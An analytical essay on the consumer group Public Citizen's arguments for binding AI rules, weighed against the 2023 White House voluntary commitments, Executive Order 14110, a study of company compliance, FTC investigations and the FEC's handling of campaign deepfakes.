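# Public Citizen's response to the Biden White House's AI commitments and executive order

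## Public Citizen and its position on AI before the July 2023 commitments

Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy group that has pressed since the spring of 2023 for binding rules on artificial intelligence, meaning statutes and agency regulations that the government can enforce against companies. It has judged three government actions by that standard: the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House starting in July 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and President Trump's revocation of that order in January 2025. The group set out most of its position before any of these actions, in an April 2023 report and a short statement on 4 May.

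Ralph Nader founded Public Citizen in 1971. The group works in Congress, in the courts and before federal agencies. It takes no corporate or government grants and is funded by supporters, foundations and sales of its publications, according to the newsletter issue that carried Hunt's *Public Citizen Report Sounds Alarm on Imminent Harms of Generative AI* (2023). Public Citizen's letter to a Senate subcommittee, *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025), describes the group as a national non-profit with more than 500,000 members and supporters. In 2023, Robert Weissman was its president and Lisa Gilbert its executive vice president. They signed a later appeal to supporters as co-presidents.

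### Pledges, orders, regulations and statutes

Much of the dispute is about the legal authority behind a rule. A company that makes a pledge can usually drop it without penalty. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It reaches private companies only where a statute already gives the government power over them, and the next president can revoke it in a day. An agency regulation binds companies, but the agency needs statutory authority to write one, and companies can ask a court to strike it down. A statute has to pass both houses of Congress, so it is the slowest of the four to obtain and the hardest to undo.

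Public Citizen had seen the difference between voluntary standards and binding rules in household products. In 2018, makers of window blinds adopted a voluntary standard against cords that can strangle small children. It gave strong protection on stock blinds but left out custom-made ones. In 2022, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, a federal agency, issued a rule extending the protection to custom blinds, and the manufacturers' association went to court to overturn it. Adina Rosenbaum, a Public Citizen attorney, described the dispute in the newsletter issue that carried Hunt's article, while the case was still open and the group was filing briefs supporting the agency.

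The federal government's main statement of principle on AI at that time, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's October 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, had less force than any of these. The *Blueprint* set out five principles. People should be protected from unsafe or ineffective automated systems and from discrimination by algorithms. They should have a say over how others use their data, know when an automated system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them, and be able, where appropriate, to opt out and reach a human being. The principles cover any automated system that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. Under the safety principle, systems should be tested before deployment, and one possible outcome is not deploying them.

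*About This Document*, a disclaimer by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, describes the Blueprint as a non-binding white paper that is not US government policy, does not require anyone to comply and creates no right enforceable in court.

### "Sorry in Advance!"

On 18 April 2023 Public Citizen published *Sorry in Advance!*, by Claypool and Hunt, its first long treatment of generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. The title comes from Snapchat, which had launched a chatbot with the warning that it could be tricked into saying just about anything, "and sorry in advance!"

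They sort the harms into five areas: democracy, consumers, inequality, workers and the environment. On democracy, they cite a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate got Google's chatbot Bard to write false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 cases. They also list deepfakes of Joe Biden and Donald Trump (deepfakes are AI-made audio, images or video that falsely show a real person saying or doing something). On consumers, they report that scammers who imitated the voices of victims' relatives took more than $11 million in 2022, and they worry that the cost of computing power will concentrate the market in a few firms. On inequality, they discuss biased image generators and a schoolteacher who lost her job after someone made sexual images of her without her consent. On workers, they describe people in Kenya who labeled violent and abusive text for OpenAI's contractor,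 at an average take-home pay of $1.32 to $2 an hour. On the environment, they focus mostly on energy use and include a forecast that search engines would need four to five times their computing power once they added generative AI.

The evidence is second-hand and uneven. Claypool and Hunt relied on press reports, academic studies and the companies' own papers rather than running tests, and they are open about mixing reported harms with expected ones. The scams and the underpaid labeling had already happened, while the flood of machine-written letters to Congress was still a prediction, though cruder bots had swamped a federal comment process in 2017. The energy figure is even less reliable, because the report's summary turns the forecast rise in computing power into an equal rise in carbon footprint, which would follow only if chips and power sources stayed the same. The report gives sound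 reasons to look harder at these products but little idea of how common most of the harms were.

Claypool and Hunt's central claim is that history "provides no reason to believe" that corporations can regulate away the known risks themselves. They argue this from the companies' motives and do not list past industries as evidence. Many of the risks, they say, come less from the technology than from firms seeking profit. A chatbot does not require abusive data collection, for instance, but a company that wants data for marketing has a reason to build one that collects it. They also argue that companies can easily reverse voluntary policies. OpenAI, under criticism and legal challenge, had stopped using customers' queries for training by default, but they noted that nothing guaranteed it would not change its mind again.

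The history Claypool and Hunt recount is more mixed than their claim about it. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 24 hours in 2016, after users taught it to produce racist statements. Facebook withdrew Galactica, a science chatbot, after three days. OpenAI at first held back its model GPT-2 in 2019 over worries about misinformation and bias. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the big firms hurried to launch competing products. These examples support a narrower, and arguably more useful, conclusion than "history provides no reason". Companies had shown some restraint, at least after embarrassment, but abandoned it once a competitor had a successful product. Claypool and Hunt grant that OpenAI and others seemed to be making good-faith efforts to find and limit some harms. They thought those efforts insufficient and the pace too fast, and they asked for a pause until the government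 had safeguards in place.

Public Citizen took the same message to a conference in Washington on 27 April, with Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California who wanted a new federal agency for AI. The invitation, Public Citizen's *Hit Pause on A.I.*, described the harms as too serious to leave solely to self-regulation. Public Citizen (2025) still cited the report in testimony to a House committee that December.

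### The statement of 4 May 2023

A week after the conference, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House. Biden dropped in to tell them they had to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. According to the White House readout (2023), the executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and committed to keep talking with the administration.

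The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023), released that morning, set out the concrete measures, none of which placed a legal duty on a company. The National Science Foundation would put $140 million into seven new AI research institutes. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would let outsiders test their models at DEFCON, a hacker convention. The Office of Management and Budget would draft a policy on the government's own use of AI.

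Weissman replied the same day, in Public Citizen's *White House Action to Rein In AI a Good First Step*. He called the announcement "a useful step forward" and praised the work on the government's own use of AI, as well as the commitments he understood companies to have made to evaluate publicly whether and how they complied with the Blueprint. He slightly overstated those commitments. As the White House described them, the companies had agreed to take part in an event at which other people would explore how their models aligned with the Blueprint, but had not agreed to comply with it.

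Weissman then asked for two things that the White House had not offered, one of which was legislation to make the Blueprint's principles enforceable. The principles use terms such as "where appropriate" and "whenever possible", so Congress would have to redraft them as duties, with an enforcer and a penalty. Weissman did not discuss this. His colleagues Claypool and Hunt had written two weeks earlier that the Blueprint missed some of the known problems with generative AI, so by their account enforcing its principles would not have been enough.

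His other demand was that Biden call for, and Congress enact, a moratorium on deploying new generative AI until there was "a robust regulatory framework". The best-known pause proposal of that spring, an open letter published in late March, was addressed primarily to AI labs and asked all of them to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 27,000 people had signed it by the time Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported on Weissman's statement. Weissman's moratorium would instead have applied to the release of new systems, with the force of law and no fixed term.

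Weissman did not define the framework that would end the pause. An undated set of recommendations from Public Citizen gives some idea of what the group had in mind: a new federal agency with at least 2,500 staff, licenses that a company must obtain before it trains or deploys certain systems, power to revoke those licenses and impose large fines, a right for injured people to sue, and no overriding of state law by federal law. The group wanted these rules "with or without a moratorium". It also called for a pause on development as well as deployment, which is wider than the pause Weissman asked for in May.

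### The argument from competition

In making his case for the moratorium, Weissman first claimed that the companies and their leading developers are well aware of the risks. If so, warning them again will not help. He then claimed that they are in an arms race in which each believes it cannot slow down.

If one company holds back a chatbot for a year of testing while its rivals release theirs, it loses customers and investment to them, and the public still faces much the same hazards from the rivals' products. Each company can reason this way, so they all release, including any that would gladly wait if the others did. Economists would call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that stops all the companies together removes the disadvantage of waiting. Weissman doesn't state this last step, but it connects his claim that companies "need to be saved from themselves" to his case for an act of Congress.

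"Sorry in Advance!" makes a somewhat different argument. Claypool and Hunt rest their case on the profit motive, which would make even a monopolist untrustworthy. Weissman's argument applies even if every executive means well, so it is harder for a well-meaning executive to answer. Public Citizen used both arguments. In an email to supporters in early May, signed by Weissman, it wrote that the companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves, "especially now that they are in an A.I. arms race". The email also asked supporters to sign a message telling five American companies to stop at once, though companies in such a race could not be expected to do so on their own.

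The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that the companies were actually unable to wait, rather than just claiming to be. The evidence for this was mixed. Altman told a Senate subcommittee on 16 May that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 to release it, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The second is that delay would do less harm than release, which the group asserted in its recommendations without trying to measure either harm. The third is that the rule would bind every significant competitor.

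That last assumption drew the most serious objection of the time. In April, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed a six-month pause because "it will simply benefit China" (Fortune, 2023). The objection has force because it applies Weissman's own reasoning to countries. If a single company cannot risk waiting for its rivals, perhaps a single country cannot either, and an American statute would put all American firms in the position of the one careful company. Public Citizen's own account of the race left it open to this objection, since the email names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent among the companies rushing ahead. Weissman did not explain in the email or the May statement what would hold the Chinese companies back.

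Schmidt was answering the open letter, but his point is weaker against a ban on deployment alone. American firms could have kept training and studying new models, and Congress could have applied the ban to Chinese products offered in the United States. The firms would still have lost revenue and what they learn from users, and with no end date those losses could have grown large. Schmidt's old company was among those a moratorium would have stopped, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. Five days after Weissman's statement, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) reported that Gates, a co-founder of Microsoft, had a similar worry about "bad guys" of any nationality.

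Altman also made an argument to the senators that bears more directly on Weissman's version. He said that releasing models while they are still weak gives the public and its institutions time to find the models' limits and work out what rules they need, whereas building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would go badly. A moratorium that stopped release but let training continue would risk something like that. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the open letter, took the other side at the same hearing. He wanted a moratorium on deployment until there were good safety cases, meaning arguments open to outside review that a product's benefits outweigh its harms. He worried about products reaching 100 million people with no external review.

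A company could meet Marcus's condition product by product, but Weissman's depended on Congress, which would have had to pass one law to start the moratorium and then agree on a whole regulatory framework to end it. Altman complained about the six-month pause that he was "not really sure what we do then". Weissman had an answer, which was to write the rules, but he set no deadline for Congress to finish them.

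## The July 2023 voluntary commitments and the objection to relying on pledges

On 21 July 2023, eleven weeks after the May meeting, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

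### What the companies promised

In the September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies promise to:

1. Test new models, using outside experts as well as staff, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, self-replication and bias.
2. Share information with governments and other companies about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, against hackers and disloyal insiders.
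4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other means of showing that audio or images are AI-made.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits, appropriate uses and safety tests of each significant new model.
7. Give priority to research on social risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

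Some of these commitments are specific enough to check, such as paying people who report flaws. Others are so loose that it is hard to say what would break them. In the passage on social risks, for instance, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

A more serious gap is that the promise to test models sets no level of danger at which a company must hold a model back. A company could find a grave problem, report it, and release the model anyway without violating the letter of the commitments. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* had at least listed not deploying a system as one possible outcome of testing.

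The commitments also covered fewer products than Biden's announcement might suggest. Those that mention particular models apply only to generative models above a certain level of power. In July, as *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out, that meant models more powerful than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the threshold to each company's own most advanced model, which brought in developers whose best models trailed GPT-4. Under either wording, those promises excluded existing chatbots and image generators, the products Claypool and Hunt had written about in April.

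Two of the five areas in Claypool and Hunt's report, workers and the environment, hardly appear in the commitments. The companies promised to support job training and climate research, but nothing about data labelers' pay or the companies' own energy use. The watermarking promise leaves out text, so it would have done nothing about the machine-written letters to Congress that Claypool and Hunt feared.

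According to the September text, the companies "intend" the commitments to remain in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. It does not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether they covered the same issues. Still, the clause makes the pledges a stopgap, and the administration described them that way. Biden said managing AI's risks would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House transcript. In its September announcement, the White House called the pledges a bridge to government action and said it was developing an executive order.

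### Public Citizen on self-policing

Web searches turn up no Public Citizen statement from 21 July 2023, though the group may have commented to reporters or in emails to supporters. Weissman's statement of 4 May predates the commitments. The clearest evidence of the group's view of such pledges comes from February 2024, when 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

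Lisa Gilbert welcomed the accord in Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* and was glad that the companies were acting voluntarily against abuses she expected to be among the most serious. Self-policing would help, she said, "but it's not enough". Her view was milder than the one in *Sorry in Advance!*, where Claypool and Hunt had seen no reason in history to believe that companies could regulate the known risks away.

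Gilbert also asked the companies to hold back technology that posed major election risks, especially text-to-video, until adequate safeguards existed. She wanted them to support pending state and federal laws on political deepfakes, and to keep dangerous new products off the market until those laws were in place. This was the group's 2023 moratorium demand limited to one field, but addressed to the companies. In effect, she was asking for another pledge, and a much more demanding one. The request to support legislation is perhaps more practical, because a company can back a bill without giving up a product.

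Other advocates had responded similarly to the July commitments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) appreciated the administration's effort but wanted Congress and regulators to impose enforceable limits. KSL's *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content* reported that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said many technology companies had a history of not keeping voluntary pledges. In the same report, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients promised to use every federal lever to enforce the commitments and said legislation was needed too.

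### Whether pledges speed up regulation or delay it

The White House and its critics both called for legislation, but it was less clear whether the pledges would make a law more or less likely. Axios' *Capitol Hill eyes AI commitments skeptically* (2023) described lawmakers of both parties who had learned from social media that promises of self-regulation lead to bills failing. A company that has already promised to behave can tell a senator that a law is unnecessary, or at least not urgent. But the article also blamed those failures on party disputes, uninterested leaders and lobbying, so it is hard to tell how much harm the promises did. Democratic senator Mark Warner saw no conflict between pledges and legislation. He urged Biden to strengthen the commitments and extend them to more products, while writing that responsibility ultimately lay with Congress.

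The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made the main counterargument. Its director, Daniel Castro, and Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst, said governments can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws and regulations, which matters when technology is changing quickly. The events of 2023 support their claim about speed, because Congress could not have passed and revised a statute as fast as the White House acted. The White House went from a first meeting to a signed list in under three months, and by September it had rewritten the scope and more than doubled the number of companies.

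None of this conflicts with Gilbert's position if the pledges are an interim measure. But Castro and Omaar wanted something more lasting, and urged the administration to keep adjusting the commitments and to steer its allies away from "heavy-handed regulations" such as the European Union's proposed AI Act. Speed is a weaker argument for relying on pledges in the long term, because companies can follow them until a law passes, even if that takes three years. Castro and Omaar needed to show that companies would keep their promises about as well as they would obey a law, but they offered only the observation that the leading companies had made clear their commitment to safe AI.

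Some critics thought the government had pushed too hard. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, a Hudson Institute article, Furchtgott-Roth and Arner wrote that the agreement was "anything but voluntary", since willing companies would not have needed to travel to the White House to sign it. If they are right, the pledges had more force than their wording suggests. But such pressure depends on which president is applying it and how much that president cares. The executive order that followed the pledges was revoked in 2025, but Wang and colleagues note that this did not formally undo the pledges.

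### Whether the companies kept their promises

A joint pledge partly solves the problem Weissman had described in May, that no company could risk slowing down alone, because each company can see its rivals make the same promise. But each still gains if it quietly skips the expensive parts while the others comply, so the pledge is much more useful when outsiders can see who is keeping it. The White House provided no way for them to see this. EPIC's *White House Announces New Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* pointed out that the July announcement gave no method for holding the companies accountable.

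Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford tried to fill the gap. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the White House's own wording. They split the loose sentence about trust and safety teams, for example, into four indicators: whether a company empowers those teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024, partly by hand and partly with an AI search tool. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

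The average score given in the text of the conference paper was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven original signatories averaged 69%.

Protection of model weights had the lowest average score, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes are too low to produce that figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated it had a program for catching insider threats.

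A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that a company broke its promise. The companies had promised to secure their weights but not to publish how they did it, and a detailed account could help a thief. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so the commitment fits them badly. The 17% is therefore good evidence that the public cannot tell how well most of these companies protect their models, but it is a poor measure of the protection itself.

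A low score is much stronger evidence of a missed commitment on public reporting, because there the companies promised to publish. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. But OpenAI, the top scorer, got no credit for reporting its flagship model's limitations or suitable uses, and the commitments call for both. The scores still depend on how the researchers read some vague wording, and the pledges covered only some models.

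The scoring could also overstate how well the companies did. Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, largely because companies that make no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight that do make them, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment. The researchers also gave a company credit for a helpful step even when its other actions undermined that step. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

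An earlier check reached similar conclusions from different evidence. For the first anniversary of the commitments, Heikkilä, writing in *MIT Technology Review*, asked the seven original companies what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found progress on testing and watermarking but less on sharing information, rewarding outside reports of flaws and publishing results.

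These findings partly support Public Citizen's objection. Companies did some of what they had promised, but after more than a year outsiders could confirm only about half of it. The study cannot show whether the pledges caused any of the good behavior, because it does not measure what the companies would have done without them. It also does not compare pledges with binding rules, and Wang and colleagues say there is still little evidence on which approach works better. They recommend that future commitments be more precise, fit each company's actual business and require evidence that the public can check.

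The White House's next major pledge came on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All but xAI had signed the earlier commitments. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an independent outside auditor to assess them and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The outside audit is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, but a report to a company's own board falls short of evidence that the public can check.

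The new accord also left the move from pledges to law uncertain. Three years after Biden said that new laws would be needed, it suggested only that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into laws and regulations. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the rules resembled what the companies were already doing.

### Enforcing a pledge as a public promise

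*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the announcement, argues that the 2023 commitments can be enforced, though critics and supporters mostly assumed otherwise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers, even a voluntary one, whether it appears in a blog post, a public forum or a contract. The FTC would not need a new AI law, because the offense is misleading people about what the company does.

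The commentary cites the many cases the FTC has brought against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for moving Europeans' data to the United States. The FTC has also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own code. Senior officials of seven companies had affirmed the AI commitments at the White House, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had discussed them or related safety measures on their own websites. Vague wording would not necessarily protect a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer. States have almost identical powers. *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, takes the same view of the FTC and the states.

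This is a good answer to the claim that pledges have no legal effect, but a weaker one to Public Citizen, which wanted rules that apply whether or not a company agrees to them. The FTC can hold a company to what it said, but it has no promise to enforce against a company that signs nothing, and a company that openly withdraws a pledge has probably stopped misleading anyone about its future conduct. The agency would also have trouble proving that a company had failed to "empower" a team. The commentary concedes that the companies agreed only to what they wanted to, that most of the FTC's privacy cases end in settlements and that the pledges are no substitute for legislation.

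It also predicted that the FTC would probably find ways to enforce the commitments, and pointed to press reports that the agency was already investigating OpenAI. More than two years later, Claims Journal (2025) described that consumer protection investigation as still under way.

A better opportunity came in 2026, when the FTC confirmed on 30 September, the day after the White House signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* dates the start of the investigation to that summer. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that in mid-October the agency sent the two companies demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. This mix of records suggests that the FTC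 may be considering a deception case, which would require it to compare what a company told the public with what it did. The FTC can compel companies to hand over the internal documents that Wang and colleagues had to do without.

So far, though, the investigation has not tested the argument. By 26 October the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026), but the press coverage describes no case against either company and does not mention the 2023 commitments. A group of state attorneys general has gone further, suing OpenAI on 14 October under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A win would show that a state can punish false assurances about AI safety, but a court could rule for them without considering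 the White House pledges.

The FTC also chooses which deceptions to pursue. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement warning companies that they risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement if they "alter or steer" a model's output to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. Public Citizen had asked for federal rules that leave state laws in place. Under the proposed policy, the FTC's authority over deception, which could make voluntary pledges enforceable, would discourage companies from obeying binding state laws.

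## Executive Order 14110 and the call for agencies and Congress to act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their pledges. It fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, mostly with instructions to federal agencies, and only a small part places duties on companies. Weissman responded the same day, before his group had reviewed the details, and said the order placed more duties on companies than it does.

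### What companies had to do

The order's main duty falls on developers of "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the text of the order, defines these as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require these developers to report their training plans, protections against theft and safety test results. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

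Biden based his authority over the companies on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which he described as a power for urgent moments such as wars and the development of COVID vaccines. He used a different law, on economic emergencies, to have the Commerce Department propose regulations requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

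The companies had promised in July to test their models and share information about risks. For the most powerful models, the order made part of that sharing a legal duty, owed to the government but not to the public. The order is less clear about whether companies had to test. Until federal testing guidelines existed, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run. After that, it had to report its results under the guidelines, which may imply a duty to test, but the order doesn't state one. The order also doesn't let the government block a model that performs badly.

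In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) said he would make companies prove that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", and share "rigorous independent test results". The order, however, contains no approval step and does not require the testers to be independent.

### What agencies had to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers look for a system's flaws. The Office of Management and Budget had 150 days to write rules for the government's own AI. Each agency would appoint a chief AI officer. Where AI affected people's rights or safety, agencies would follow minimum practices, such as checking for discrimination, telling people that AI was in use, and letting them appeal an unfavorable decision to a human. The practices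 would also apply to AI that agencies bought.

Several of these practices came from the Blueprint, which Weissman had wanted Congress to make enforceable. Biden's order made part of it binding on the federal government, but it included exceptions for national security systems and gave injured people no right to sue under the order.

Biden's instructions also did not cover the independent regulators, which the order excludes from its definition of an agency. He only "encouraged" bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission, the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to use their powers. These regulators deal with many of the scams and consumer abuses that Claypool and Hunt had described in April.

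### Weissman's statement

In Public Citizen's *Biden's New Executive Order Is a Commendable First Step In Regulating AI*, Weissman called the order "a vital step" but "only a first step". He listed five things he was particularly pleased to see.

His description of the order was furthest from its text when he welcomed "requirements for AI-generated content to be properly labeled". The order places no such requirement on companies. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on labeling tools and another 180 to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget then had 180 more to tell agencies how to label the government's own content. If both agencies had used their full time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

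Weissman also praised "affirmative duties on companies to test the safety of their products". This description is closer to Biden's speech than to the order, which requires companies to report on a few very large models and imposes no similar duty for most AI products.

Weissman was partly right about protection against "algorithmic racism", the first item on his list. Biden told the attorney general to coordinate the enforcement of existing civil rights laws, and told other officials to write guidance on matters such as tenant screening and hiring by federal contractors. These steps could help people if agencies followed through, but they created no new ban on discrimination. Biden also asked the attorney general to report within a year on AI in policing and sentencing. Common Dreams (2023) reported that Caitlin Seeley George of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called law enforcement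 a "gaping hole" in the order. She was generally less enthusiastic about the order than Weissman, and warned that agencies might do the bare minimum.

Weissman was more careful about the other two items. He welcomed "a focus" on potentially catastrophic uses and "an emphasis" on preventing monopolies, and the order has both. It required the Department of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways to regulate models that might do so. It also required agencies working on AI rules to use their existing powers to promote competition, as far as they thought appropriate.

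He also praised the order for recognizing that the government can set standards as a major buyer of technology. This was arguably his best point, because a buyer can insist on safeguards without a new statute. Biden used federal money similarly in biology, telling agencies that fund life-science research to make grantees buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. But such pressure works only on companies that want the government's business, and the next president can change the terms.

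Weissman's main reservation was that White House measures are "no substitute for agency regulation and legislative action". He wanted agencies and Congress to "take the baton" so that a handful of corporations would not determine the future. Biden also said at the signing that "we still need Congress to act". Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer called executive orders limited and said he and the president agreed on the need for legislation. The content of a law remained in dispute, and Weissman did not discuss it. His statement also omitted, without explanation, the moratorium he had demanded in May. Gilbert's request to the companies in February 2024 shows that the idea had not disappeared.

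### The charge of overreach

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, criticized the order for adding regulation. In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice vice president Carl Szabo called it a "back-door regulatory scheme" and said Biden should have looked at how existing rules could deal with AI. Axios' *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) reported that Szabo also said the order would keep new competitors out of the market, and noted that the three companies also belonged to industry groups that welcomed it. The Washington Times (2023) reported that NetChoice also said red tape could help China.

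The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2023), an advocacy group, argued that turning the industry's own safety tests into formal government reviews would slow innovation and protect big firms, which can afford to comply. It also accused Biden of using "national security" as a pretext for stretching the Defense Production Act, and cited what it considered earlier abuses of such terms, including tariffs on Canadian and European metals.

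The order's text gives only limited support to the complaint about innovation. The reporting duty applied to developers working on an enormous scale, so it seems unlikely to have kept startups out, and NIST was writing guidelines, not conducting reviews. Still, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that voluntary guidelines could become mandatory, and one passage of the order supports him. In it, Biden told officials to build NIST's framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then take steps to make those guidelines mandatory. This is also the order's clearest example of the agency regulation Weissman was asking for.

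The legal objection is stronger. The reporting duty's stated purpose was to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense. A law about industrial supply is a plausible basis for asking who owns the largest computing clusters and how well they are guarded, but a less natural basis for supervising the safety of commercial models. Chilson (2024), of the Abundance Institute, complained more broadly in testimony to Congress that the order imposed new burdens without congressional authorization.

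Like Weissman, Patrick Hedger, who ran the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, argued that "Congress should be legislating on this issue", though he wanted a law based on "facts, not fear" and presumably a much lighter one than Weissman did.

Weissman responded to the general argument about innovation the following May, when he called the choice between innovation and regulation "a false dichotomy," arguing that regulation makes innovation smarter and safer. He gave no examples, and calling the choice a false dichotomy does not answer the Alliance's more careful question of whether a particular rule's benefits outweigh its costs.

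### Deepfakes and the Federal Election Commission

Public Citizen was already trying to apply an existing law to AI, an approach close to what NetChoice recommended. In May 2023 it asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) to confirm that a law against "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes in campaign advertising. The commissioners split 3–3, so they did not invite comments. In Public Citizen's response, Weissman called this "a shocking failure even for a notoriously feckless agency". The group filed again on 13 July, and the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments. They received more than 2,000.

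The request was fairly modest. The FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024) records that the rule would have applied to candidates and their agents who misrepresented opponents through deliberately false AI content, and would have exempted clearly labeled ads. Public Citizen acknowledged in its comment that such a rule would not cover outside groups.

On 19 September 2024, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the FEC declined to start a rulemaking. According to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the commission found that the law already applies to fraud by any technology and chose to decide individual cases as they arose. It adopted this view in an interpretive rule, which passed 5–1, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, the political consultants'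 association. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024) points out that such a rule is guidance and does not bind campaigns. The rule also leaves open whether a deepfake of a candidate's words counts as fraudulent misrepresentation, the main question Public Citizen wanted settled.

Sean Cooksey, the commission's Republican chairman, thought the law generally does not cover fake videos of an opponent. In *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, he explained that it stops a candidate from posing as an opponent's campaign or party in order to damage it. His example was a Republican congressional campaign in 2000 that attacked its Democratic opponent in a letter on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. He argued that a fake video of an opponent is more like defamation, which state courts handle. He added that the commission lacked expertise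 in AI, that campaigns had used AI little so far, and that a rule could violate the First Amendment.

Cooksey cited earlier cases in which the commission had allowed even fabricated statements if the advertisement properly identified its real source. Public Citizen was therefore asking for a considerable change, even if a fake video of a candidate could be said to pretend to speak for that candidate. If Cooksey was right, Weissman was wrong that existing law prohibits fraudulent deepfakes, "period". NetChoice's argument is also weaker, because existing federal law mostly did not cover this widely feared use of AI.

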